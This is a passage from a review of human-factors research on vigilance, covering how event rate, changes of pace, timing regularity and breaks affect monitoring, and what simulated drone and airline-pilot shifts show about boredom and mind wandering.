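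The false alarms fell much further, from 23.2% at the slow rate to 4.2% at the fast one. If these are percentages of the harmless tones, the slow group reported about 22 of the 95 it heard in 20 minutes, and the fast group about 25 of 595. Adding the correct reports gives about 26 presses for the slow group and 28 for the fast one, so people seem to have pressed the button about as often at either speed. A similar number of presses looks like caution when it is spread over six times as many tones, and Richter and colleagues did find a stricter criterion at the fast rate. They found no reliable difference in sensitivity.

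Richter and colleagues preferred Jerison's explanation that every event requires a small act of attention, so a fast display takes more effort to watch and people respond by attending to fewer events. On this view, students with the fast display missed signals because they hadn't listened properly, and their stricter criterion was a by-product. The data are also consistent with a simple reluctance to press the button more often.

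Signals were also rarer among the fast tones, at one in 120 compared with one in 20, so some of the difference could come from expectation. But detection was still worse when other researchers added signals at the faster rate to keep the proportion constant, according to the National Academies. People also rate their mental workload higher when the event rate goes up.

#### When speed lowers sensitivity

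In 1979, Raja Parasuraman compared 15 events a minute with 30 and concluded that the faster rate reduced sensitivity (d′) over a watch only when watchers also had to remember a standard. An older experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, is consistent with this. Participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds (30 a minute) and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. They could compare the discs with each other, so they did not have to remember a standard. Detections and false alarms both tended to fall during the watch, but d′ did not change.

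According to *The effect of event rate on sustained attention and stress states* (2002), Judi See and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that the loss of sensitivity depended on the event rate, as well as on whether the task required comparison with a remembered standard and whether people judged a sensory feature or something more like a symbol. The meta-analysis covers far more data than any single experiment, but many of the studies it pooled are probably open to the objection about very few false alarms.

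Part of the effect may arise because people run out of time to respond. A thesis, *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, also compared 15 and 30 events a minute. At the slow rate, people took longer and longer to respond but still detected most signals. At the fast rate, response times stayed constant and detections fell substantially. One explanation is that people slowed down at both rates. With four seconds between events, a slow response still counts, but with two seconds it may come too late and be scored as a miss. Misses would then increase while the recorded response times, which include only responses made in time, hardly changed.

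*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for this. Participants watched pairs of colored letters for 40 minutes, at 30 pairs a minute, and pressed a key for 40 critical pairs. Half had to remember which combination was critical, while the other half could compare the two letters on the screen. Performance declined similarly in both tasks unless the researchers applied a response deadline in the analysis, in which case it declined more steeply in one. Eye tracking also showed that people took increasingly long to move from one letter to the next and then to respond. The study didn't vary the event rate, so extending the deadline result to fast displays is an inference.

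If the inference is right, speeding up a display should harm performance most when each event disappears quickly. An operator who can return to an event later might lose only a little time. Switching between sight and hearing may also help. The National Academies report that the effect of event rate disappeared in an experiment where people alternated between watching a display and listening to an equivalent one.

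### Changing the rate during the watch

Judith Krulewitz, Joel Warm and Theodore Wohl (1975) ran the experiment closest to tempo variation. Four groups began with 20 minutes at either 6 or 21 events a minute. For the next 40 minutes, two groups stayed at the same rate and two switched to the other. The important comparisons are between groups that had the same rate in the second phase but different rates in the first.

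According to the National Academies, people who switched from a slow display to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who watched the fast display from the beginning. People who switched from fast to slow did better than those who watched the slow display throughout. In both cases, the change of pace exaggerated the usual effect of the new rate.

Earl Wiener found something similar in 1977 when he changed the event rate between sessions but kept it constant within each one. The National Academies therefore suggest that the cause is contrast, with thirty events a minute feeling faster to someone who is used to five.

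Neither of the main theories of the vigilance decrement easily explains the results of the 1975 experiment. If watching uses up attention, the people who began with the slow display should have had more left for the fast one, but they did worse. If monotony is the problem, both changes should have helped, but only one did. Contrast alone can explain both results. A change in either direction may also make people more alert, with contrast having the stronger effect when the pace rises, but the experiment provides no direct evidence of this.

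#### Pace and expectation

Changing the pace in this experiment also changed the proportion of events that were signals. With 12 signals in 20 minutes, a display at 6 events a minute shows 120 events, and one in 10 is a signal. At 21 events a minute it shows 420, and one in 35 is a signal. Someone who moves from the slow display to the fast one has therefore learned to expect a much higher proportion of signals than the fast display contains.

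This expectation should have worked against the result that Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl found. People trained with frequent signals detect more of them later, so the group that started slow, with one signal in 10 events, should have done better on the fast display than the group that had seen one in 35 throughout. It did considerably worse. The group that started fast had learned that signals were rare, yet it did better than its comparison group after the display slowed. Expectation about the proportion of signals therefore cannot explain either result, and it may have made the effect of pace look smaller than it was. The number of signals per minute stayed the same, so anyone judging by that rate would have noticed no change.

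Expectations formed in the first phase of an experiment also seem to matter more when events come quickly. In *The event rate context in vigilance*, Krulewitz and Warm (1977) kept the event rate constant for each person at 6 or 30 a minute. In the first phase, either one event in 40 or one in 8 was a signal. This proportion affected later detection at the fast rate but hardly at all at the slow one.

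Raising the proportion of signals helps somewhat, but there is little sign that a modest rise prevents detection from declining over time. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch streams of images for targets, which stayed on the screen longer than the other images and made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the total. More frequent targets led to more responses and higher sensitivity (d′), but detection still declined over time as d′ fell and the criterion rose. Even 10% is far above what most supervisors see, so the result may not apply to a system that produces one real fault a month. It does suggest that adding a few signals to a display that already has many would not prevent the decline.

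### Other sudden changes in demand

A task can become harder without any change in its event rate. The National Academies discuss two experiments that, like the 1975 study, compared people whose task changed partway through with people who had the new version from the start. In a 1990 dissertation, Jonathan Gluckman switched people between one monitoring task and two simultaneous ones. In a 1992 report, Judi See changed how much the signals stood out. The results of the two experiments differed from each other and from those for event rate.

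| What changed during the watch | After a change to the harder version | After a change to the easier version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event rate (Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl) | Worse than people who had the fast rate throughout | Better than people who had the slow rate throughout |
| Number of tasks (Gluckman) | Same as people who had two tasks throughout | Worse at first than people who had one task throughout |
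| Salience of signals (See) | Same as people who had faint signals throughout | Same as people who had clear signals throughout |

Gluckman's result for the easier version could mean that people need time to recover from a heavy load, or that they were still dividing their attention out of habit. In either case, reducing their workload did not immediately restore their monitoring, which matters for any system that alternates busy and quiet periods.

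See's results help interpret the experiment in which sounds suddenly became louder and detection improved for the rest of the session. That improvement could have come from the surprise or from the louder sounds being easier to judge. In See's experiment, people who switched to clearer signals did no better than people who had always had them, which suggests that the clarity helped and the change itself added nothing. A designer who can make a signal clearer should probably do so for the whole shift.

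The three experiments changed different things, so their differing results may not contradict each other. Each also made only one change per person, so the results may not hold for repeated changes. After ten changes of pace, someone may have stopped noticing the contrast or learned to prepare for the next one.

A change from a very slow event rate to a very fast one is a particular concern in emergencies. When something goes wrong in a nuclear power station, scores of lights and warnings can come on together, and only a small share of them help with diagnosis. If the contrast effect carries over to control rooms, a quiet shift makes the operator worse at handling these alarms, beyond any effect of boredom or drowsiness. Occasional busier periods might reduce the contrast, though none of these experiments tested that.

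### Regular and irregular timing

Jane Mackworth's habituation theory implies that irregular timing should make a monotonous display less monotonous, because habituation builds up more slowly when events arrive at unpredictable moments. Richter and colleagues tested this by playing tones to students at two average rates, one every 12 seconds or one every 2 seconds. At each rate, half the students heard the tones at exact intervals. For the other half, the gaps varied from 6 to 18 seconds at the slow rate and from 1 to 3 seconds at the fast rate.

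Irregular timing lowered detection from 79.3% to 69.0%. It did not shrink the difference between the fast and slow displays, although habituation theory predicts that it should. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and participants showed a weak tendency towards a stricter criterion. Richter and colleagues suggest that people become less willing to keep listening without the rests that regular timing allows.

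The study is better evidence about average detection than about decline, because detections did not fall reliably during the hour in any condition. About 30% of the people who came to the laboratory could not tell the two kinds of tone apart, so the researchers turned them away, and they suspected that this screening had left them with unusually committed listeners. Each of the four groups had only ten students.

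In a more recent experiment, irregular timing did a different kind of harm by increasing false alarms. *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks* (2024) reports on 29 people who watched white bars flash on a screen for 24 minutes. Most bars lasted a quarter of a second, and the signals were bars that lasted half as long. The gaps between bars were either always two seconds or varied from 0.6 to 3 seconds. Detection fell from 82% in the first six minutes to 60% in the last six, with no reliable difference between the two schedules. The false-alarm rate was 15% with irregular gaps and 4.3% with regular ones. Sensitivity was lower with irregular gaps, and responses were slightly faster.

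These students became less cautious under irregular timing, whereas those in the 1981 experiment became, if anything, more cautious. The tasks may explain the difference. Uneven gaps could make it harder to judge how long a bar lasts, because that is a judgment of time, while judging a tone's loudness is not. The event rate in the bar task was also high, which may have led students to press before they were sure.

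The statistics in the 2024 paper overstate the certainty of its findings. The published effect sizes fit the other figures only if the analysis treated each person's four blocks as coming from four different people. If the standard errors are doubled to allow for the worst case, the difference in false alarms is still about three standard errors, but the difference in sensitivity is only about 1.6, which could easily be chance. The paper's main claim, that people with more self-control cope better with irregular timing, has the same problem, because it rests partly on a correlation of 0.35 with sensitivity among 14 people, which is too weak to be significant in a group of that size.

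In an earlier 40-minute version of the bar task, performance declined under both schedules and was worse overall with irregular events. Irregular timing therefore impaired performance across the studies, though the results differ on whether it increased misses, false alarms or both.

Predictable timing may also affect how useful an alert is. In an experiment with a perceptually difficult task, a visual cue appeared suddenly just before every event. The cues slowed the loss of sensitivity when events came at constant intervals. With variable intervals, they raised sensitivity overall but did not prevent the decline. Constant intervals also improved performance independently of the cues. Alerts that come before every event seem to work better when the watcher already expects the event, but this finding may not apply to occasional alerts at unpredictable times.

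#### Predictable signals

Events on a display can come at regular intervals even when the signals among them do not. If a tone sounds every two seconds, the listener knows when to listen but not which tone will be louder. According to the National Academies, people also detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals themselves come at regular intervals.

People can also pick up much subtler patterns. Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2005), in *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance*, found that watchers used slight regularities in the timing of signals to anticipate the next one. This helped in a traditional vigilance task, where people respond only to signals, but worsened performance in a modified task, where they respond to every harmless event and hold back for signals. Helton and colleagues took both results as evidence against the idea that watchers respond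 mindlessly, since people who had stopped thinking about the task would be unlikely to learn its timing.

This is a problem for anyone who inserts test faults to keep operators attentive. If the tests come on a regular schedule, operators may learn when to expect them and do well without being any more attentive in between. Irregular tests avoid this. Operators will probably catch fewer of them, but the lower score could be a more accurate measure of how well they monitor.

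### Mixing strong and weak stimuli

A display can also vary in strength while its pace stays the same. In *Energetic effects of stimulus intensity on prolonged simple reaction-time performance*, Langner, Willmes and colleagues (2010) gave people three 25-minute tasks in which they responded to each visual stimulus as fast as possible. Some stimuli were easy to see and others hard, and they appeared either in separate blocks or mixed together.

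Mixing weak and strong stimuli made the slowing of responses less steep for weak stimuli and steeper for strong ones. If monotony were the cause, mixing should have reduced the slowing for both. Langner and colleagues had expected the pattern they found if the cause was mental fatigue, because adding strong stimuli gives some relief from the constant effort of responding to weak ones, while adding weak stimuli makes an easy task more tiring.

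This is fairly good evidence against the idea that variety is useful in itself. It applies only partly to supervisors, though, because people in these tasks responded to every stimulus and never had to wait for a rare event, so they had much less opportunity to become inattentive without noticing it. The result also concerns response speed, and the steeper slowing for strong stimuli need not mean that anyone would miss them.

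A mixed display could still be worthwhile if the weak stimuli matter most, because operators are most likely to miss those. But the same results also support making the weak stimuli stronger, which is simpler.

### Short breaks

A break temporarily reduces the event rate to zero. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Herbert Jenkins in which participants watched a version of Mackworth's clock for double jumps and pressed buttons in response to occasional flashes of light. Without breaks, they detected fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced both declines and took up about a tenth of the session.

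In the same year, P. D. McCormack reported that response times lengthened during a watch and improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. A longer interruption produced a larger improvement. This is consistent with people recovering something during the break, since its length should have mattered less if the benefit came only from breaking the monotony. The result is not conclusive, because a longer break also feels like more of a change.

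Jenkins's breaks, which came at fixed times, are the clearest success among these experiments. They kept participants attentive without an irregular schedule or a period of faster events. To get a similar break, an operator who must not look away would need a colleague to take over for half a minute, which might be too short for the colleague to understand what is happening in a complicated process.

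### Alternating fast and slow spells

In these experiments, slower spells and breaks improve detection, while faster spells and irregular timing worsen it. Changing the salience has no effect beyond that of the new salience level, and mixing strong and weak stimuli improves detection of one kind but worsens detection of the other. These experiments provide no good evidence that variety improves detection when the average demand stays the same.

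Alternating between slow and fast event rates would improve detection in the slow spells and worsen it in the fast ones, and the harm would usually outweigh the benefit. Suppose a display runs at 6 events a minute for ten minutes and then at 21 a minute for ten. The slow spell contains 60 events and the fast spell 210. If signals make up the same share of events throughout, 78% of them arrive during the fast spell, when people are most likely to miss them. Detection would then have to improve much more in the slow spell than it declines in the fast one to keep the overall detection rate from falling. If signals instead arrive evenly over time, each spell contains half of them, and the gain is more likely to offset the loss.

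The case against alternating speeds is weaker for very quiet systems. The slowest display in these experiments still showed five or six events a minute, and no session with a change of pace lasted much more than an hour. An operator who sees six targets in four hours has almost nothing to judge, and going from one event an hour to one every ten minutes would hardly strain their attention. Finding out whether it would stop them from drifting off would require experiments with longer sessions and fewer events.

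## Simulated shifts: boredom, distraction and mind wandering

A simulated shift can last four hours and contain one important event an hour. The operator gives instructions as well as watching, and is free to read, talk or look away, as people are in many control rooms. Simulators therefore show how people spend long quiet periods, which laboratory vigilance tasks mostly cannot. But each operator encounters so few important events that their detection score means little.

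### Four hours with four targets

An earlier and larger trial used the MIT drone simulator in which nine students had to find six targets. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) tested 39 people in groups of three, with each person supervising their own four vehicles. Software crashes spoiled the data of nine people, leaving 30 with an average age of 23. About two in five had military experience.

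Each session contained four hidden targets. One more could be found from the start of each hour, so nobody could finish early. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. Participants chose places to search, classified the targets they found, approved missile launches against hostile ones and answered text messages from a command center. The computer scheduled the vehicles and prompted participants to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

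Hart left each group alone in a mock command center with snacks, internet access on a second screen and whatever they had brought. Each participant earned $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

Cameras filmed the whole session, and Hart's team sorted every moment into one of three states:

- Directed attention meant that the person appeared to be watching or using the simulation and doing nothing else.
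- Divided attention meant that the person's eyes were on the screen while they ate, stretched, talked or played a game such as Minesweeper on top of the simulation.
- Distracted attention meant that the person was ignoring the simulation, for example by reading, sleeping or talking with their back to the screen.

Three raters agreed completely on the five videos they all coded. This shows the rules were easy to apply, though they covered only posture and gaze. Hart also notes that one camera filmed all three people in a session, so the view of each was not ideal.

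On average, participants spent 34% of the session with their attention directed at the simulation, 22% with it divided and 44% distracted. They spent most of their distracted time on phones, email, homework and books, and much less on conversation, meals or sleep. Individuals ignored the simulation for between 7% and 79% of the time.

Directed attention fell by 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by another 7 points in the third, then leveled off. Combined with the session average, these changes imply that people's attention was directed for about 46% of the first hour, 34% of the second, 27% of the third and 29% of the fourth.

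Hart describes this as a loss of vigilance, but it reflects how much people looked, whereas the vigilance decrement is a decline in how well they detect or respond. Participants may simply have learned how little there was to see. In the later experiment, nine students each did two sessions, and several told Mkrtchyan and colleagues that after the first they no longer had to watch as much to feel satisfied that the mission was going well.

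The evidence that these people were bored is also indirect. Hart inferred boredom from their behavior, their comments in the final survey and pained looks on the videos, but did not ask them to rate it. A person can pick up a phone because it is interesting, without feeling the discomfort that defines boredom. Operators did rate their boredom in a 1975 simulation of radar control and, according to Mkrtchyan and colleagues, those who reported high boredom reacted more slowly and performed worse than those who reported low boredom. That is a correlation too, and operators who were struggling or sleepy might well have rated the task as more boring.

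### People made their own work

Hart expected the three schedules to keep people busy for about 15%, 10% and 5% of the session. Required tasks took only 2.4% of the session when the computer prompted a review every 10 minutes, 1.7% at 20 minutes and 1.6% at 30 minutes. But people in all three groups were busy for about the same share of the session, 11.4% on average. They spent the rest of their busy time on search tasks and new plans that nobody had asked for.

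Participants did a lot of optional work. Each called up a new plan about 190 times without a prompt, while the computer prompted them about 24 times on the fastest schedule and 8 times on the slowest. There were signs of the same behavior in an earlier experiment with a much busier version of the simulation, in which the prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. People who otherwise followed the prompts faithfully replanned more often than asked when the prompts were slowest. Hart concludes that people are uncomfortable with very low workloads and want at least a moderate one.

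This result is discouraging for tempo variation, but the test was weak. Each person had one constant schedule, and the difference in required work between the fastest and slowest schedules was about two minutes in four hours. A change that small could easily be masked by 190 voluntary replans. A larger change might have mattered. Still, a designer who adds a few requests an hour to an interface like this one shouldn't assume that they will set the operator's pace, because operators with tools at hand already set their own.

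The extra work was useful for some parts of the mission but not others. People who were busier found targets sooner, and differences in busyness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their scores. They also destroyed hostile targets sooner. But their vehicles were slightly worse at tracking targets, which the computer did best without human intervention, and they answered the command center's questions about the situation less accurately (a correlation of −0.50).

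Hart did not assign anyone to be busy, so these figures can't establish that activity improved or harmed anything. One of the correlations may be an artifact. People with more required work took longer to respond to messages and search requests, and Hart suggests that boredom had used up their mental capacity. But the measure of required work included the time each person spent on the required tasks, so working slowly would by itself raise a person's figure.

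### The published study is probably the same experiment

Cummings and colleagues describe a four-hour simulation of several unmanned vehicles in which operators had to respond every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer mostly paid attention, but the second best, who was only 1% worse, kept switching between the simulation and other things.

All of this matches Hart's thesis, which Cummings supervised. Hart's two best performers differed by 0.05 on an eight-point scale, or a little under 1%. MIT News reports in *Driving drones can be a drag* that participants in the published study kept themselves busy 11% of the time, which is also Hart's figure.

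The reports differ in a few details. Cummings and colleagues say that the second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session and that four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. Hart gives 37% for the second-best performer and says that three of the top five were distracted for more than a third. MIT News mentions a personality survey, whereas Hart lists a psychological profile among possible improvements for a repeat of the experiment. The researchers may have rescored the videos, added a questionnaire later or included somewhat different people. The samples very probably overlap, perhaps completely, so the two reports are best counted as one experiment.

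According to the abstract of the published study, reaction times to the system's prompts "generally decreased" over the four hours, "as did participants' ability to maintain directed attention." Taken literally, this means people responded faster as the shift went on, which is the reverse of a vigilance decrement and could happen through practice. But the sentence pairs the change with a loss of attention, so it may have been meant to say that responses got worse. Hart's averages cover the whole session, so they cannot show which reading is right, and the phrase does not prove that people slowed down.

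### Good performers who looked away

The finding that attracted most notice is that some of the best operators were often distracted. Hart ranked people by how many targets they found and destroyed and how quickly, on a scale from 0 (best) to 8 (worst). The average score was 2.2. The top eight were as follows:

| Rank | Score | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
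| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

Mkrtchyan and colleagues, citing Hart, say that the second-best performer was distracted for about 45% of the time and the best for 10%. Hart's figures are 37% and 12%. Mkrtchyan and colleagues seem to have mistaken the second-best performer's directed attention, which was 45%, for his distraction. The error matters because they modeled their alerts on his behavior.

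He was 28, had served in the military and spent about two hours of the session arguing about politics with his back to the screen. During the argument he turned to check the simulation about 42 times an hour. Each time, the woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her laptop, and she didn't finish among the top eight. The winner was a 19-year-old student who sat in a silent room and barely spoke.

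Hart concludes from cases like these that distraction can keep the mind alert if people switch back often enough. MIT News went further and reported that operators performed better with a little distraction, but the data do not support that. Participants as a whole were distracted 44% of the time and the top eight 41%, which is about what we would expect if distraction had no effect on scores.

Across the full sample, people whose attention was directed at the task for more of the session tended to score better. The correlation was 0.37, which in a sample this size is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. When Hart grouped people by how well they destroyed hostile targets, the best group was distracted for 41% of the time and the worst for 56%.

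Individual scores are also unreliable. A participant could find at most four targets and destroy at most two, so one lucky search could move someone several places up the ranking. Hart acknowledges that the hidden targets did not behave identically for everyone. The people in sixth and seventh place ignored the simulation for about 70% of the session and still scored far better than average, which suggests that inattention did not lower scores very much. The second-best performer's result is therefore weak evidence that regular glances are enough.

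That is easy to believe because everything happened so slowly. Unlike a double jump on Mackworth's clock, a target in this simulation could be available for hours, and the replanning button kept blinking. An operator who glanced over every minute and a half would miss almost nothing. The same habit might be disastrous for someone watching for a pedestrian. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, a doctoral thesis from MIT, partly supports this. It tested a computer model of operators against experimental data and found that lower attention went with worse performance, and that the loss was larger when the task was difficult.

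To find out whether distraction helps, researchers would have to allow phones and conversation for a randomly chosen half of the participants and ban both for the rest. Comparing people who chose to look away with those who didn't cannot show whether distraction helps, because someone who can follow a drone mission during an argument may be unusual in other ways.

The time people spend distracted also varies between samples, so the figure of almost half, which comes from one experiment, does not hold for every group. Mkrtchyan and colleagues' nine students had the same simulator, snacks and second monitor, but were distracted only 12% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the group not being easily bored. The students averaged 7.8 on the Boredom Proneness Scale, compared with about 10.5 for the US population. Within the group, though, scores on the scale did not predict performance,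 and the best and worst performers had the same score.

#### Low demand compared with moderate demand

Hart also asked whether performance drops when people have very little to do, as it should if they do best at a moderate level of demand. The thesis compares the quiet four-hour session with the earlier, busier version, which kept people occupied for 30% to 70% of the time. Both the best and the worst scores came from the quiet session. More than a third of its participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody managed in the busier version, but five destroyed none.

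Hart concludes that the expected drop at low demand "does not hold true" for this kind of work, but writes more carefully in the results chapter that the experiment neither confirmed nor disconfirmed it, because the three groups ended up equally busy. The more careful statement is right. The busier sessions lasted ten minutes and contained up to five hostile targets, while the quiet one lasted four hours and contained two, and its vehicles moved at a tenth of the speed. Destroying two targets in four hours is easier than destroying five in ten minutes, whatever the effect of boredom. The wider spread of scores may be the more useful result, because an average can hide a few operators who do almost nothing, and safety engineers have to worry about those operators.

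### What pilots think about when a flight goes well

Videos cannot show whether someone facing the screen is thinking about it. Researchers need thought probes for that. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) used them with 18 airline pilots in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 11,000 hours of flying experience. Each flew an arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport beside a second pilot who was working with the researchers.

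Every two minutes during the descent, an experimenter in the cockpit asked what the pilot was thinking about. The pilot answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for something else about the flight, such as planning ahead, or 3 for anything unrelated to the flight. Each pilot answered eight of these probes, for a total of 144.

The pilots could automate more of the descent by letting the flight computer decide when and how fast to descend, or less by making those decisions themselves and entering each altitude and speed. The aircraft had to cross two points on the arrival at set altitudes, one of them also at a set speed, so the researchers could record whether each pilot was on track to meet these requirements. They also noted whether either pilot was operating the automation when the probe came.

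| Situation at the time of the probe | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less automation | 50% | 29% | 21% | 24 |
| More automation | 27% | 56% | 18% | 120 |
| Missing the required altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% | 28 |
| Meeting it | 26% | 53% | 21% | 116 |
| Operating the automation | 47% | 51% | 2% | 43 |
| Not operating it | 24% | 52% | 25% | 101 |

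Pilots planned ahead more when they used more automation, as its designers had promised, but their minds did not wander more. Unrelated thoughts were more common when the descent was going well, at either level of automation, and when no one was operating the controls. While a pilot was operating the automation, that pilot was thinking about something unrelated at only one probe in 43.

This last contrast is the most relevant one for tempo, because it suggests that asking pilots to act would bring their minds back to the flight, at least during the action. But the pilots chose when to interact with the automation, and they probably did so because they were already thinking about the flight. The study doesn't report how long their thoughts stayed there afterwards. A system that requested an action every ten minutes might hold a pilot's attention for ten seconds and have no effect on the rest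 of the interval.

The percentages are also less reliable than 144 answers would suggest, because the answers came from only 18 people and answers from one person resemble each other. Casner and Schooler do not describe any adjustment for this. Only 28 probes came while a pilot was missing a target, and pilots reported unrelated thoughts in two of those. One or two pilots whose minds wandered often could noticeably shift such percentages.

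Pilots' minds probably wander more on real flights than they did in this simulation. Unrelated thoughts made up 18% of all the answers, well below the roughly 30% of waking life that Casner and Schooler cite for people in general. But the simulated descent was short and demanding, and the pilots knew that someone was assessing them and may not have wanted to admit to daydreaming. Casner and Schooler expect higher rates on long cruises, where there is less to do.

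The pilots' minds wandered mostly when the task left them attention to spare, which Casner and Schooler take as a sign of discipline. They think the design of the automation may encourage mind wandering, since pilots have little reason to think about a system that nearly always works, and they warn that more reliable automation could lead to more unrelated thought. They suggest systems that "check in" with pilots during quiet periods by giving them a task. In earlier work, Casner found that even perfunctory conversation about where the aircraft was and where it was going could restore pilots' awareness of their position.

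Mind wandering during automated flight may also impair pilots' manual flying later. Inside Science describes another experiment by Casner's team, in which 16 airline pilots flew the same type of simulator while testers switched off parts of the automation and introduced failures. The testers again asked the pilots about their thoughts every two minutes. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even those who rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

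These mental skills may fade in pilots who stop following the flight in their heads. Or pilots with weaker skills might find an automated flight harder to follow, so their minds might wander more. If the first explanation is correct, a tempo change that only woke pilots up at intervals would not be enough, because they would also need to keep working out where they were.

### A late decline among drone operators

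The MIT sessions contained too few events to track accuracy over time. A simulation at the University of Central Florida came closer to a laboratory watch. For two hours, 131 students supervised four drones and had to respond to an event about twice a minute. Two of their tasks involved checking images. In one, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. The diamonds were easy to see, but counting them took some care. In the other, they had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, which differed slightly in size and gun length, and then authorize or refuse a strike.

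The software proposed an answer for every image, and the student had to confirm or change it within 30 seconds for the diamonds and 20 seconds for the tanks. The proposals were correct 87% of the time for a randomly chosen half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

Accuracy in counting diamonds went up and down but showed no lasting decline. Accuracy with the tanks fell, mainly in the second hour and mainly among students with the less reliable software. Their accuracy was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, when it was far below its starting level (an effect size of about 2, where 0.8 counts as large). In the last 15 minutes, both groups returned to their starting accuracy. Students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

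This differs from the usual laboratory pattern, in which most of the decline happens within half an hour. The sudden recovery resembles that of Mackworth's watchers after their telephone message. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a last effort. If so, their recovery is as hard to explain with resource depletion theory as the telephone result was.

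Some of the rises and falls in accuracy may have had nothing to do with the students. Each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each type, so a single mistake changed a person's accuracy on that type by more than ten percentage points. Both groups also got worse at the same times. Diamond counting dipped in the second and fourth quarter-hours whatever the software's reliability, and accuracy with the tanks dipped by nearly the same amount in the sixth. If everyone saw the images in the same order, a few hard ones could have caused these dips. The software's reliability also varied slightly between quarter-hours. A study that shuffled the images for each participant would provide better evidence of a real decline.

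The changes in the students' moods fit a dull job better than an exhausting one. Their engagement with the task fell steeply over the two hours, but they did not become more distressed. They rated the workload at about 36 out of 100, whereas people doing demanding laboratory vigilance tasks usually report high workload and rising stress. Students who were more distressed at the end had skipped more images.

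Over time, the students agreed less often with the software's proposals about the tanks, even when it was usually right. This is surprising, because tired operators might be expected to accept whatever it proposed, which takes the least effort. They relied on it more than its accuracy justified at first, and too little by the end. Perhaps they no longer made the effort to judge its answers. Whatever the reason, this was not automation complacency, and it shows that bored operators can fail by ignoring good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

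### Whether laboratory declines carry over

Hancock and Warm disagree about results like these. Hancock blames dull laboratory displays for the decline in detection, so the decline should shrink when people have varied work and some say in what happens. Warm blames monitoring itself, so it should appear in realistic work too.

The clearest evidence for Hancock's view comes, surprisingly, from experiments Warm took part in. In 2005, he and his colleagues had people look out for threat warnings during a simulated mission of about half an hour, and detection declined as usual. In a follow-up two years later, participants still had to find the threats but could then destroy them with the mouse, and the decline disappeared. This result also fits older experiments by Jack Adams, whose participants monitored many sources for hours with little or no decline.

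People with real monitoring jobs also get more breaks than laboratory participants, as Casner and Schooler pointed out in 2015. Experimenters who forbid people to look up from a screen take away the short rests that helped so much in Jenkins's version of the clock test. Hart's participants gave themselves plenty of these rests, which may partly explain why distraction hurt their performance so little, although nobody has tested this.

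The Florida study supports Warm, because the students' accuracy fell on the harder of the two image tasks even though they had seven kinds of task to switch between. Simulated driving studies also support him. People are less alert when they take over the wheel after a spell of automated driving. Tired drivers are also more likely to switch the automation on, so the people who use it most may be those least fit to supervise it. In Hart's experiment, attention fell by more than a third between the first hour and the third, even though the operators had a great deal of freedom. Hancock could reply that this freedom meant little, because the vehicles moved so slowly that an operator's decisions had almost no visible effect for many minutes.

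Neither view explains all the results. People lost interest fairly reliably in these simulations, as Warm would expect of monitoring jobs, but whether they then missed things depended on the task. Accuracy suffered when the judgment was hard and had to be made within 20 seconds. It held up when the judgment was easy, and there is no clear sign that it fell when events remained until the operator responded. Taking action also seems to help, provided it has a visible result. This supports changing what operators do when an event occurs, and only indirectly supports changing how often events occur.

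All of these simulations leave out the situation that most worries power station designers, a jump from hours with little to do straight into heavy demand. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu point out in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations* that nuclear operators may face this jump, and they built a simulated control room to study it. Hart's participants never faced such a surge. An operator who glances at the screen every 86 seconds can keep up with one target an hour, but after a reactor fault the same operator might have to make several decisions between glances, with only a vague idea of what the plant had been doing before.

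## Trials of alerts, prompts and changes of pace

Designers could try to win back an operator's attention during the quiet hours, before a fault demands it, by making the system change from time to time. The case for doing this rests on four premises:

1. When a system stays quiet and steady, the operator's attention drifts.
2. A change in the system brings it back.
3. The change keeps working after many repetitions.
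4. It costs less than the lapses it prevents.

In the simulated shifts, people watched less as the hours went by, which supports the first premise fairly well. Testing the other three requires trials of actual alerts, prompts or changes of pace. Ideally, such a trial would also include people who get alerts or events at a steady rate, because there is no reason to vary the rate if a steady one works just as well.

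### Who has proposed varying the pace, and why

Mkrtchyan and colleagues built their alerts because they knew of almost no earlier attempts to redesign a system for operators with too little to do. They took the idea from the second-best performer in Hart's experiment, who kept switching between the simulation and an argument. They reasoned that if regular switching had worked for him, a system might prompt other people to switch too. This assumes that switching also helps when a system prompts it, whereas he chose when to look back at the screen.

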